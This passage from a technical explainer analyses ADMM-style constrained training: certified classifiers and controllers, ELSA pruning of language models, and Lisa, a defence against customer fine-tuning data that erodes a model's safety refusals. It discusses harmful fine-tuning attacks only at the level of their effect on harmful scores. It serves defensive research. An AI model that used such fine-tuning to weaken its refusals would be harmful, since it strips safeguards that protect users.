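f(θ) − r · log det M(θ),

where M(θ) is the matrix that must stay positive definite and r is a small positive number. In the example with one hidden unit, the determinant is 2 − a² − b², so the added term grows without bound as the weights approach the edge of the disc. After each gradient step, the algorithm computes a Cholesky factorisation of M(θ), which exists only if the matrix is positive definite. It needs this factorisation for the gradient anyway, so the check is free. T can be trained along with the weights, because the barrier does not require the inequality to be linear.

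The barrier therefore guarantees that the weights being trained satisfy the inequality at every step, whereas ADMM guarantees this only for the feasible copy. But training with the barrier has to start from weights that satisfy the inequality and take steps short enough not to violate it. If the original model breaks the limit, a developer would first have to project it or shrink its weights until it complied.

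### Imitating an expert controller

For controllers, the property to prove is stability. *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Yin, Seiler and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to copy an expert controller's commands, and requires that the controlled machine return to rest and stay within given limits on the way. The paper assumes that the machine obeys known linear equations.

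Suppose the state of the machine is a single number x, and the next state is 1.2x + u, where u is now the controller's command and not the ADMM multiplier. Without control, x grows by 20% in every step. With the linear controller u = kx, the next state is (1.2 + k)x. To prove stability, one can look for a number p > 0 such that px² falls in every step:

(1.2 + k)²p < p.

This condition multiplies the unknowns k and p. Substituting Q = 1/p and R = kQ turns it into

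−Q < 1.2Q + R < Q,

which is linear in Q and R. The certified region, where px² ≤ 1, consists of the states with |x| ≤ √Q. If the safe range is |x| ≤ 2, requiring Q ≤ 4 keeps the region inside it. A machine that starts in the region then never leaves it and gradually comes to rest. With several state variables, p and Q become matrices and the region becomes an ellipsoid.

A network's commands are not a fixed multiple of the state, so Yin and colleagues also need limits on its tanh units. The output of tanh is always between 0 and 1 times its input, but that range is too wide to prove stability. If the command is u = −0.8 · tanh(x), a factor of 0 would leave the next state at 1.2x, which is unstable. For x between −1 and 1, the factor is at least 0.76, so the next state is between 0.40 and 0.59 times x and the controller is stable. The certificate therefore holds only in a limited range of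 states. Some limit is necessary, because above x ≈ 4 this controller is too weak to stop x from growing.

Yin and colleagues combine the weights with these factors in a matrix H(θ), which plays the role of k. The conditions on the certificate form a linear matrix inequality in Q and R, and the coupling is

H(θ)Q = R.

The θ-update trains the network to match the expert's commands, with extra terms that pull H(θ)Q towards R. The certificate update then uses a convex solver to choose Q and R that satisfy the inequality, with an objective that also favors a larger certified region. Finally, the multiplier accumulates the remaining difference between H(θ)Q and R. H(θ) is a nonlinear function of the weights, so the usual convergence theorems do not apply.

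They tested the method in simulation on three systems, always with two hidden layers:

| System | State variables | Units per layer | Rounds | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 10 | 16 | 0.17 |
| Small-scale aircraft | 2 | 16 | 20 | Not reported |
| Vehicle keeping its lane | 4 | 10 | 20 | 0.14 and 0.08 |

The experts for the pendulum and the vehicle were model predictive controllers, which plan several steps ahead. The vehicle's network took about 0.012 seconds for 500 steps, compared with 0.38 seconds for its expert. For the aircraft, the network's certified region was larger than that of its expert, a standard linear controller. Putting more weight on the region's size enlarged the region further but made the imitation less accurate. The two gaps for the vehicle come from a similar comparison, in which the run with more weight on the region ended with the smaller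 gap.

### What a gap of 0.17 does to the guarantee

Yin and colleagues write that "any converged solution provides a safe NN controller". This is correct if the coupling H(θ) = RQ⁻¹ holds exactly, but they measured a gap between the two sides at the end of their runs. The certificate therefore proves stability for RQ⁻¹, not for the trained network.

In the example with one state variable, Q = 4 and R = −1 satisfy the inequality, since 1.2Q + R = 3.8. They give a certified controller with k = −0.25, which shrinks the state by 5% in every step. If the trained controller has k = −0.08, the gap is 0.17, the same as for the pendulum, but the state grows by 12% in every step. Starting from 0.1, it leaves the safe range after 27 steps. If the certified controller had k = −1 instead, a gap of 0.17 would be harmless, because the state would still shrink by at least 63% in every step.

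The gap alone therefore doesn't tell us whether a controller is safe, although the trained controllers may well be stable. It has to be compared with the margin by which the certified controller satisfies the stability condition, which Yin and colleagues do not report. The margins may be thin, because the certificate update enlarges the region until some part of the inequality prevents further growth. But the gap for the pendulum is spread over a matrix of 462 entries, or about 0.008 for a typical entry.

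ADMM's stopping rule is even less informative. It depends on H(θ)Q − R, which can shrink because Q and R both shrink, even if neither controller changes.

### Why the feasible copy cannot replace the trained one

With the classifiers, the developer could avoid this problem by releasing z, but Yin and colleagues cannot, because RQ⁻¹ is not a network of the required kind.

The pendulum controller has 20 hidden units. One 20 × 20 block of H(θ) describes how the outputs of these units feed into their inputs. In a layered network, only the first layer feeds the second, so at most 100 of the block's 400 entries can differ from zero. The corresponding block of R has no such restriction, so the solver may fill all 400. In a network built from RQ⁻¹, each unit's input could therefore depend on the outputs of all the units, including its own. Running this network would require solving a system of equations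 at every time step, after showing that the system has exactly one solution.

Researchers study networks of this type, which they call implicit networks. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) uses them to control machines, subject to a condition on the size of their internal weights. But their design differs from that of the controller Yin and colleagues set out to train.

One could also force the unwanted entries of that block of R to zero. This constraint is linear, so the certificate update would remain convex. The feasible copy would be a layered network with some extra connections that skip layers, and a computer could run it directly. But the limits on the tanh units come from the trained copy's weights, and different weights can push the units outside the range where those limits hold, so the developer would still have to verify the result.

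### Certifying the finished network

The remedy is to stop training, fix θ and look for a new certificate. H(θ) is then a known matrix, so finding p, or its matrix counterpart, is a convex problem. Any certificate the solver finds applies to the deployed network, however large the gap was. If the solver finds none, the network may still be safe, because some stable controllers don't satisfy the inequality.

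Yin and colleagues point out that the problem is convex for fixed weights, but they do not report solving it for their trained controllers. Their reported sizes for the vehicle's certified regions come from the Q that ADMM produced. Soletskyi and Dalrymple did recompute the bound for their finished classifiers.

*Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction--Diffusion PDEs* also requires this check. It trains a controller much as Yin and colleagues do, but for a system that spreads through space, such as heat in a rod. Describing such a system exactly takes infinitely many numbers, and the controller receives only some of them. A stable simplified model does not guarantee a stable real system, so the certificate adds a term for everything the model leaves out. The controller runs about a thousand times faster than the expert it imitates.

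*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* uses the check as a "certification gate" that a controller must pass after training. If the controller fails, training can resume with a penalty for violating the inequality, although the paper calls this a heuristic. According to the paper, the guarantee does not depend on which algorithm produced the weights.

If the final check provides the proof, ADMM is only a way to search for networks that are likely to pass, and its value depends on how it compares with other search methods.

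### ADMM against projected gradient descent

Direct comparisons exist for linear controllers. *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies* (Havens and Hu, 2021) fits a matrix K to an expert's noisy commands under the same kind of stability condition. Because RQ⁻¹ is itself a linear controller, any permitted Q and R give a usable controller, so projected gradient descent can run directly on Q and R. ADMM trains K separately and couples it to Q and R through the constraint KQ = R.

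For each type of expert, Havens and Hu used ten random systems, each with four state variables and two commands. Fitting without constraints often gave unstable controllers, while both constrained methods always gave stable ones. Neither constrained method was consistently better than the other. When the expert was optimal for a standard quadratic cost, projected gradient descent did better with few demonstrations, but the difference became small as the number of demonstrations grew. Havens and Hu suspect that the remaining differences come from the settings they chose for each algorithm.

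*Imitation Learning of Stabilizing Policies for Nonlinear Systems* (East, 2021) repeated the comparison on systems with polynomial equations and two state variables. In the first problem, ADMM came close to the expert within a few rounds from every random start, while projected gradient descent often got stuck in poor solutions. In the second, no permitted certificate could prove the expert's controller stable, so neither method could copy it exactly. ADMM took up to 200 rounds and ended with a larger error than in the first problem, but it still did better than projected gradient descent. It also needed ρ = 1000, whereas ρ = 1 had worked for the first problem.

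For the capped classifiers in the 2022 table above, by contrast, projected gradient descent was ten times faster than ADMM and five percentage points more accurate. So which method is better depends on the problem. None of these experiments involved more than a few hundred weights.

A newer alternative puts the projection inside the network. *LMI-Net* (Tang, Goertzen and Azizan, 2026) adds a final layer that moves the network's raw output to a point that satisfies a linear matrix inequality. The layer uses Douglas–Rachford splitting, an algorithm closely related to ADMM, and training passes gradients through it. In one test, the network designs a controller and its certificate for each of a family of linear systems. The constraint applies to the output each time the network runs, so it can hold for new inputs too. Tang and colleagues prove that the layer converges to a permitted point. They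 also report that, when the test systems differed from the training ones, the layer's outputs met the constraints much more often than those of networks trained with penalties.

### Larger classifiers and a power grid

ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, return to the limit on a classifier's ratio, but with the change of variables that Yin and colleagues used for controllers. This removes the need to fix T. They call the method Lip-Loop, and it too minimises the ratio alongside the loss instead of capping it. On handwritten digits, it reached a bound of 9.8 with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 13.2 and 96.3% for the 2020 ADMM method and 16.9 and 97.2% for the barrier.

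With this improvement, the method no longer produces a feasible copy that one could release, because the coupling is again H(θ)Q = R with no pattern of zeros in R. The paper does not discuss this drawback. Although ul Abdeen and colleagues describe their bounds as certified, they report neither the final gap nor a separate check of the trained weights.

They tested Lip-Loop only on points in the plane and handwritten digits. For larger networks, they replaced ADMM with RS-LMI, which adds a penalty to the loss for each layer. The bound is then the product of the layers' ratios. They describe this kind of estimate as often loose. To save time, the penalty tests each layer only on a few random combinations of its inputs, chosen before training.

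| Data | Network | Accuracy | Bound | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3 layers | 98.8% | 15.09 | 39 s | 0.21 GB |
| Small colour photographs | 6 layers | 83.1% | 13.58 | 1,102 s | 0.24 GB |
| ImageNet photographs | ResNet-18 | 63% | 65,464 | 1,533 s | 5.41 GB |

ul Abdeen and colleagues state that these bounds hold with high probability. That seems too optimistic, because training can adapt the weights to the few combinations that the penalty tests. A layer could greatly amplify a change that none of them contain and pay no penalty. It would be cheap to compute each layer's true ratio after training, which would settle the question. On ImageNet, the bound would be of little use even if it were exact: for a photograph whose top score leads by 10, it rules out only changes to the input shorter than 0.0001.

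*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method of Yin and colleagues to a neural network controller for wind turbines in a small power grid. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the grid's frequency drops, and the turbines must briefly deliver extra power to keep it above 59.5 Hz. In a detailed simulation with a 0.75 MW shortfall, the frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without the controller and to about 59.5 Hz with it.

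In the simplified model used for training, however, some runs went slightly below the frequency limit. Kamal and colleagues attribute this to errors in imitating the expert and suggest training with a stricter limit to allow for them. Such errors matter because ADMM never enforced the limit. The matrix inequality covers only stability, and the network learned about the limit from the expert's commands, which came from an optimisation problem that included it. The stability condition also leaves out the disturbance.

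The controller in the detailed simulation also differs from the one in the inequality, because an added rule sets small commands to zero. The paper does not report the network's size, the final gap or the training time, so it does not show whether the method now works on networks larger than those of 2020, which had 20 to 32 hidden units.

### What the solver costs

Pauli et al. and Yin et al. both warn that the work of a standard semidefinite solver grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, which in the classifier are the weights. Each certificate update took 111 seconds for the digit network, which has 10,000 weights. If the cubic growth continued, one update for a language model with seven billion weights would take about a trillion years. Training only 40 million LoRA weights would reduce this to about 200,000 years, but the inequality would no longer be linear, because LoRA multiplies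 two trained matrices.

The work grows even faster for the controllers. R has roughly as many entries as the square of the number of hidden units, so the work grows with the sixth power of that number, and doubling the units makes an update take up to 64 times as much computation. Llama 2 with seven billion weights has about 350,000 hidden units in its feed-forward layers alone. For a network of that size, R would have more than 100 billion entries, compared with 462 for the pendulum.

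These are extrapolations for general-purpose solvers, and methods that exploit the structure of a network can do far better. The barrier method factorises its matrix one layer at a time. For a layer with 11,000 units, this takes roughly a trillion operations, less than a second on a modern graphics processor. But finding the best bound for a finished network can still be infeasible. In the same 2022 paper, Pauli and colleagues trained an image network with a ratio of at most 1. They could not solve the full problem for it afterwards, so they used a coarser calculation, which gave an average bound of 1.4.

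The certificates above also do not apply directly to transformers, because they rely on units whose slope stays within known limits. Attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so their slope grows with the input and no finite κ holds for all inputs. Extending the certificates to transformers would require restricting the inputs to a bounded range and deriving new inequalities for attention layers.

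Even then, the certificate would limit how quickly the output changes but wouldn't require the model to refuse anything. If a model refuses one harmful prompt, a small κ would guarantee that it also refuses prompts whose numerical representations are close enough. But a rewording can change every token, so its representation may be too far away for the guarantee to apply. A small κ would also make it harder for the model to respond differently to two prompts that differ by a single "not".

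## ADMM on language models: forcing weights to be sparse

The networks in the previous section were small mainly because every certificate update needed a semidefinite solver. Pruning requires most of the weights to be zero, and its projection needs only a sort to find the k largest. Lee and colleagues used this projection in their method, ELSA, to run ADMM on language models of up to 27 billion weights. ELSA shows that ADMM can impose an exact constraint at this scale, although the constraint does not concern the model's behaviour.

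Developers prune language models to save memory and time. With 90% of its weights removed, LLaMA-2-7B takes up 2.9 GB instead of 13.6 GB and generates text about 2.5 times as fast on a consumer graphics card.

### From single layers to the whole model

Earlier work on language models applied ADMM to one layer at a time. Boža first chooses which weights to keep in a layer, then uses ADMM to adjust them so that the layer's outputs on 128 sample texts stay close to the original ones. Once the choice is fixed, the loss and the permitted set are both convex, so ADMM converges to the best solution. The θ-update has an explicit formula, and ten rounds are almost enough. Only one layer needs to be in GPU memory at a time, so Boža could prune models with 70 billion weights on two 16 GB cards. The best results came from a version that removes weights gradually over the first 15 of 20 rounds, and the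 convergence proof covers only the last five. ALPS, another layer-wise method, uses ADMM both to choose which weights to keep and to adjust them.

Quantisation allows each weight only a few values. Its projection is even simpler because it rounds each weight separately. This let Huang and colleagues, whose convergence theorem Lee and colleagues borrow, use a variant that updates only a random selection of the entries of z in each round. Accuracy on small colour photographs rose from 82.7% to 84.9%. The variant would not work for pruning. If the old z is (1, 0) and the new projection is (0, 1), updating only the second entry gives (1, 1), which has two nonzero weights when only one is allowed.

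Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results of earlier methods at high sparsity to their layer-wise approach. Small errors in each layer compound, and reproducing a layer's old outputs is only a proxy for predicting text well. ELSA therefore trains the whole network on the ordinary language-modelling loss.

### How ELSA trains

For LLaMA-2-7B at 90% sparsity, ELSA takes 4,096 steps with Adam, each on a batch of eight sequences of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of web text. After every 32 steps it projects θ + u and updates u, so a run has 128 rounds.

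The projection differs slightly from the plain one, which treats a change of a given size as equally harmful in every weight. ELSA chooses the z with at most k nonzero entries that minimises

Σᵢ vᵢ (zᵢ − θᵢ − uᵢ)²,

where vᵢ is Adam's running average of the squared gradient for weight i. Adam stores these averages anyway, and they roughly indicate how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The solution keeps the k entries with the largest vᵢ(θᵢ + uᵢ)². If θ + u is (0.5, 0.1) and v is (0.01, 1), the scores are 0.0025 and 0.01, so the smaller weight survives. This is still a sort, and z still meets the limit exactly.

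The usual measure of a pruned model is its perplexity, the exponential of the average −log π_θ per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, the weighted projection reduced perplexity from 29.4 to 28.2 at 70% sparsity and from 65.4 to 48.7 at 90%. The weighting is off by default in the code that Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) released as *ELSA*, so a developer who copies the example commands gets the plain projection.

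The coupling strength ρ is constant at 50% and 60% sparsity. At 70% and above, it starts at zero and rises along a cosine curve, reaching its full value only at the end of training. This lets the model adapt to the data almost freely early in training, while the projections select different sets of weights.

### Perplexity, data and cost

Unpruned, LLaMA-2-7B has a perplexity of 7.26 on C4. Lee and colleagues report these values after pruning:

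| Weights removed | ELSA | Boža's method | ALPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.81 | 8.97 | 9.02 |
| 60% | 11.34 | 11.47 | 11.30 |
| 70% | 14.08 | 22.20 | 20.37 |
| 80% | 19.56 | 58.63 | 47.22 |
| 90% | 23.14 | 287.1 | 180.9 |

At 50% sparsity, ELSA did worse than every method it was compared with except the crudest, which removes the smallest weights. At 90%, its perplexity was about an eighth that of ALPS, the best layer-wise method.

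However, ELSA used 32,768 sequences of data, while the layer-wise methods used 128. Lee and colleagues partly address this with a test on a model of 125 million weights. Matching the original outputs worked better with little data but soon stopped improving, while using the ordinary loss kept improving results as data increased. Computing time does not explain the gap, since ELSA took 7.12 GPU-hours and ALPS took 12.57.

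To separate the effect of ADMM from that of the data, one can prune the model once and then retrain the surviving weights on the same number of sequences. Lee and colleagues did this with Wanda, which removes the weights with the smallest product of absolute value and typical input size. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, repeated the comparison and added their own method, ETAPS. The table gives C4 perplexity for LLaMA-2-7B:

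| Method | Experiment by | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, then full retraining | Lee and colleagues | 34.87 | 53.62 | 71.64 |
| Wanda, then full retraining | Randrianantenaina and colleagues | 24.30 | 39.50 | 68.62 |
| ELSA | Lee and colleagues | 23.14 | 28.39 | 40.10 |
| ELSA | Randrianantenaina and colleagues | 23.20 | 28.14 | 39.98 |
| ETAPS | Randrianantenaina and colleagues | 17.39 | 22.12 | 33.22 |

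The ELSA results held up almost exactly, but the plain retraining baseline improved so much that ELSA's advantage at 90% sparsity shrank from about 12 points to 1. The advantage remained large at 95% and 99%, so ADMM seems to help when very few weights can be nonzero.

ETAPS removes weights in 32 stages, training a selection of about 1% of the weights between stages, and never lets a removed weight return. It ranks weights by their absolute value times the average size of their gradient. Unlike ADMM, it uses no multiplier and no second copy of the weights. Even when Randrianantenaina and colleagues removed all the excess weights in one cut and then trained the same small selection, perplexity on C4 was 23.14, the same as ELSA's, although clearly worse than ELSA's on a second test set taken from Wikipedia. ETAPS meets the limit as exactly as ELSA does, because it also sets the excess weights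 to zero. The projection ensures this exactness, so any advantage of ADMM must be in the quality of the weights it finds.

These results come from single runs. Randrianantenaina and colleagues tuned the learning rate for their own method but used the recommended settings for ELSA. They also measured the total memory used by the weights, the optimiser and any extra variables, which was 132 GiB for ELSA, 104 GiB for full retraining and 26 GiB for ETAPS.

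For larger models, Lee and colleagues offer a low-precision variant, ELSA-L. It stores the feasible copy in 8 bits, stores u in a smaller format, and uses an 8-bit version of Adam. Together, these changes cut the memory for the optimiser and the ADMM variables by 55%. Lee and colleagues used ELSA-L to prune Gemma-2-27B to 90% sparsity on four GPUs. When Randrianantenaina and colleagues repeated this, the perplexity on C4 was 29.3, compared with 9.3 for the unpruned model. The perplexity was 337 with SparseGPT, a popular layer-wise method, and 18.4 with ETAPS.

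When Lee and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, using ELSA to make the model 90% sparse reduced its average accuracy from 59.7% to 38.5%. Random guessing would score about 36%, so the model had lost most of the ability these benchmarks measure. The rival methods did no better than guessing, so ELSA still performed best, but the result casts doubt on the paper's claim that models at 90% sparsity retain "high model fidelity".

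### A coupling strength far below the threshold

Lee and colleagues support ELSA with a convergence theorem, which in the worst case requires ρ to be more than twice the smoothness constant L. Their experiments use values of ρ from 0.0001 to 0.2. For LLaMA-2-7B at 90% sparsity, ρ ends at 0.001, so L would have to be below 0.0005 to meet this requirement.

Nobody has computed L for such a model. It is at least as large as the sharpness at any point, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction there. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) calls calculating sharpness exactly infeasible for models with billions of weights and uses an approximation, checked against the true sharpness on a model with 14 million weights. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) instead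 measure the critical sharpness, which is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. Computing it takes five or six evaluations of the loss, and they tracked it on models with up to seven billion weights.

The same relation shows how small 0.0005 is. If L were that low, plain gradient descent would keep reducing the loss at any learning rate below 2/0.0005 = 4,000. Sharpness also tends to rise during training until it reaches the highest value at which training is stable for the given learning rate. For Adam with ELSA's momentum setting, Kalra and colleagues derive a limit of 38 divided by the learning rate, or 380,000 at ELSA's initial rate of 0.0001.

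This number is not directly comparable with L, because Adam rescales each weight by the typical size of its gradient. If the gradient has length 1 and is spread evenly over 6.5 billion weights, its typical component is about 0.00001. A rescaled sharpness of 380,000 then corresponds to an ordinary sharpness of about 4. This is only a rough estimate, because real gradients are not spread evenly and a short pruning run may not reach Adam's limit. But the estimate would have to be too high by a factor of several thousand for the theorem to apply.

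The same numbers may explain why ELSA works with such a small ρ. A weight that is 0.02 away from its target is pulled toward it with a strength of 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002, which is about the size of the typical gradient component. With ρ = 8, which the theorem would require if L were 4, the pull would be 0.16, more than 10,000 times the typical gradient component, and the weights would hardly respond to the data.

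When ρ is too small, the choice of surviving weights may never settle. Take the loss ½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½(θ₂ − 1)², for which L = 1, and allow only one nonzero weight. The best permitted points are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Start both copies at (1, 1) with u = 0, and let the projection keep the first weight when there is a tie:

| Round | z with ρ = 2 | z with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1.33) |
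| 3 | (1, 0) | (1.33, 0) |
| 4 | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) |

With ρ = 0.5, the multiplier of the removed weight grows until that weight displaces the other one, and the two alternate forever. The theorem's conclusion cannot hold here because this problem has no ρ-stationary points when ρ is below 1. Huang and colleagues warn that such points may not exist when ρ is below L. Every z in the table still has only one nonzero entry.

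A rising ρ may turn this alternation into a useful search that tries many weights before settling on a choice. But ELSA's ρ reaches its maximum only when training stops, and even that maximum is probably too small for the theorem to apply.

### Other gaps between the theorem and the runs

The theorem also assumes that each θ-update comes very close to the exact minimiser. Developers can check this with a test from Huang and colleagues, which requires the length of the θ-objective's gradient after the update to be at most ργ times the smaller of the consensus gap and the distance θ just moved, where γ is the permitted relative error. With ρ = 0.001, γ = 0.1 and both distances equal to 10, the limit is 0.001. Thirty-two Adam steps on small batches are unlikely to meet this limit, and Lee and colleagues do not report checking. If ρ is also below the weak convexity constant μ, the θ-objective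 may have several minimisers or none.

The proof also requires that the z-update never raise the augmented Lagrangian, but the weighted projection can raise it, because the augmented Lagrangian measures the difference between the copies with equal weights. In the example with θ + u = (0.5, 0.1), the weighted projection keeps the second entry and leaves a squared distance of 0.25, whereas the plain projection would leave 0.01. Using the same weights vᵢ in the pull on θ would fix this if they were constant, but Adam changes them at every step.

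One step in the appendix proof for ELSA-L is wrong as written, because it relies on the permitted set S being finite to show that z must eventually stop changing along a convergent subsequence. The argument comes from work by Huang and colleagues in which weights can take only finitely many values. In pruning, the surviving weights can take any value, so S is infinite even if only one weight may be nonzero. The 2026 conference version still contains this step.

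The error is easy to repair. Earlier steps of the proof show that successive θ's grow closer together and that the errors in the θ-update vanish. The gap θ − z therefore tends to zero, so z approaches the same limit point as θ. A limit of vectors with at most k nonzero entries also has at most k, so this point is permitted. In each round, z is at least as close to θ + u as any other permitted point, and this inequality still holds in the limit, which is what ρ-stationarity requires. The repaired proof requires S to contain its boundary, but S need not be finite. For exact updates, the theorem of Themelis and Patrinos already covers such sets.

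Restricting z to a finite set also keeps it bounded, whereas sparse weights can grow without limit. Lee and colleagues assume bounded weights in the theorem for ELSA-L but not in the one for ELSA. The ELSA theorem therefore gives no guarantee if the weights have no limit point. In the ELSA-L proof, only u is rounded, but the method also stores z in low precision.

With these repairs, the theorem holds for an idealised algorithm, but it does not explain why ELSA works. The evidence that ELSA works is the perplexity of the pruned models.

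### What carries over to safety limits

ELSA shows that a developer can store a second copy of the weights that satisfies the constraint, plus one multiplier per weight, for a model with billions of weights. It also shows that training remains stable when a projection interrupts it 128 times. The extra memory was about a quarter of what full retraining needs. The final projection enforced the sparsity limit exactly, and it would do the same for a cap on the total change from the original model.

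A limit on refusals has no such projection. ELSA can run 128 projections because a sort takes little time compared with 32 training steps. For a list of harmful prompts, each projection would be a separate fine-tuning run (see the section on the ADMM updates). Even if each run took ten minutes, 128 of them would take 21 hours, compared with 1.8 hours for a complete ELSA run. Testing the model on the list also checks the refusal limit only for those prompts, whereas counting the nonzero weights checks the sparsity limit for every input.

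These experiments also do not show how pruning affects refusals. Lee and colleagues measured perplexity and answers to standard test questions, and their example commands use the base version of LLaMA-2-7B, which was not trained to refuse requests. Randrianantenaina and colleagues point out that such measures do not fully capture whether a model stays safe. Pruning a safety-trained model with ELSA on web text would carry the same risk of weakening its refusals as ordinary fine-tuning.

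## Safety fine-tuning that alternates data sets or restricts weight changes

Companies that sell access to language models often let customers fine-tune them. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model on them, runs it, and is liable for its output. Some of the examples may be harmful, and the provider cannot easily identify them. Two kinds of defence resemble parts of ADMM. One alternates between training on the customer's data and on the provider's own safety data, and keeps the resulting weights close to each other. The other restricts how the weights may change.

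### Lisa: two alternating states

The best-known method that alternates data sets comes from *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). The paper measures damage by the harmful score, the share of answers to 1,000 unseen harmful prompts that a moderation model flags as unsafe. The researchers first trained Llama 2, with seven billion weights, on safe answers, and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples of sentiment labelling. The model's harmful score was 34.6% when all the examples were clean and 49.1% when 5% of them were harmful. Its accuracy on the task was 95.3% in both cases.

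Their first remedy was to alternate. In each cycle, the model trains for some steps on safety data (the safety state) and then for some steps on the customer's data (the user state). Let f be the loss on the customer's data, as before, and s the average loss on the safety data. The aim is to minimise f + s. The provider would like to spend few steps on safety, since it pays for them again with every customer, but plain alternation then hardly helps. Lisa adds a proximal term, a penalty on the squared distance from the weights at the end of the other state. The table gives harmful scores for sentiment labelling with 10% harmful examples:

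| Safety steps / user steps per cycle | Plain alternation | Lisa |
|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | 37.3% | 35.3% |
| 500 / 500 | 46.0% | 37.9% |
| 100 / 900 | 48.4% | 40.9% |
| 0 / 1,000 | 51.6% | 32.0% |

Plain alternation was unstable when there were few safety steps. The weights kept moving far in each state, and the gradient of f + s did not settle near zero. Huang and colleagues conjecture that each state pulls the weights towards a model that suits only one data set. The proximal term is meant to limit this drift.

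Let z be the weights after the safety state and θ the weights after the user state. Lisa's two updates are

z ← the minimiser of s(z) + (ρ/2)‖z − θ‖²

θ ← the minimiser of f(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ − z‖²

In practice, each minimisation is a fixed number of gradient steps, by default 100 for z and 900 for θ, with ρ = 1.

### What the theorem proves

The convergence theorem for Lisa assumes that both states find exact minimisers, that both losses have smoothness constant L, that the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property holds, and that some subsequence of the weights converges. If ρ is above L, then

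∇s(z) + ∇f(θ) → 0.

In the theorem, the gradients of f and s are taken at different points, θ and z, and nothing guarantees that these points are equal. The limit is therefore not necessarily a stationary point of f + s, although Huang and colleagues call it one. At the limit, the θ-update gives ρ(θ − z) = −∇f(θ), so θ and z are equal only if each gradient is zero on its own, which requires a model that is already stationary for both data sets separately.

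As an example, the earlier loss f(θ) = ½(θ − 3)² can be paired with the safety loss s(z) = ½z², which is smallest at the aligned model's weight, 0. Their sum is smallest when both use the weight 1.5. With ρ = 2, Lisa converges to θ = 1.8 and z = 1.2. The gradients there are −1.2 and 1.2, so they cancel, as they must by the theorem, but neither copy of the weight equals 1.5.

The paper also says that a large ρ is necessary for guaranteed convergence, but the proof shows only that it is sufficient. In the example, L = 1, yet Lisa converges for every positive ρ. At ρ = 0.5, the copies end further apart, at 2.25 and 0.75.

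A larger ρ brings the copies closer together in the limit but slows training. Starting from 0 with ρ = 100, θ would eventually reach 1.51, but after ten cycles it is only at 0.27. If a provider stops there, the model is safe mainly because θ has hardly moved from its starting point.

### Scores, accuracy and cost

Something similar may explain part of Lisa's success. Raising ρ from 0 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 49.0% to 36.3% and accuracy from 95.4% to 94.5%. When Huang and colleagues removed the safety data and kept only the proximal term, the harmful score fell further. These are averages for Llama 2 on sentiment labelling, with between 0% and 30% harmful examples:

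| Training | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.3% | 95.3% |
| Plain alternation | 46.1% | 95.2% |
| Safety data mixed into the customer's data | 43.3% | 95.3% |
| Lisa | 39.6% | 94.8% |
| Proximal term without safety data | 32.5% | 87.0% |

So staying close to the previous weights protected the model's refusals, and the safety data mainly let the model learn the task while keeping some of that protection.

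The method also worked on other tasks. For Mistral, 10% harmful examples gave these results, with the harmful score first and task performance second:

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Lisa |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment labels | 51.2% / 93.9% | 39.8% / 96.0% |
| News topics | 52.4% / 91.9% | 40.5% / 89.6% |
| School mathematics | 46.9% / 24.3% | 36.7% / 28.0% |
| Following instructions | 38.5% / 45.6% | 33.1% / 41.4% |

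The other two models did not show this gain in mathematics. Lisa reduced accuracy from 22.1% to 17.9% for Llama 2 and from 6.6% to 2.4% for OPT, a model with 2.7 billion weights.

Lisa adds little overhead. A thousand steps took 125 seconds instead of 116, and memory use rose by 3.1 GB to 51.1 GB. But filtering the data worked about as well. When Huang and colleagues removed flagged examples before ordinary fine-tuning, the average harmful score was 39.1%, compared with 39.9% for Lisa without a filter and 34.2% for both together. This comparison favours the filter, because the same moderation model flagged the examples and graded the answers. The researchers tested Lisa only on models aligned by supervised training, not by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

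### From Lisa to ADMM

Lisa has two copies of the weights and a quadratic term that couples them. Its potential function, the quantity that falls in every cycle of the convergence proof, is

f(θ) + s(z) + (ρ/2)‖θ − z‖².

This is ADMM's augmented Lagrangian without the multiplier, so it has the weakness of every quadratic penalty, because the pull between the copies vanishes when they are equal. Adding a scaled multiplier u would fix this, and both copies in the example would then converge to 1.5.

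That is still a compromise, because s enters as a loss with a fixed weight of 1. Suppose the provider requires s ≤ 0.5, which in the example means weights between −1 and 1. One must then replace s(z) with the indicator of the permitted set. The updates of θ and u are the usual ones of ADMM, and the safety state becomes a projection:

z ← the weights nearest to θ + u for which s(z) ≤ c

For the example, this is the convex problem solved earlier, with the limit at 1.

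| Method | θ | z | Safety loss at θ | Safety loss at z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa, ρ = 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.62 | 0.72 |
| Lisa with a multiplier | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| ADMM with the limit s ≤ 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither of Lisa's copies meets the limit, so the provider has no feasible model to release. Multiplying s by 2 would move the minimum of f + s to 1, but the provider would have to find that multiplier by tuning, as with a fixed penalty.

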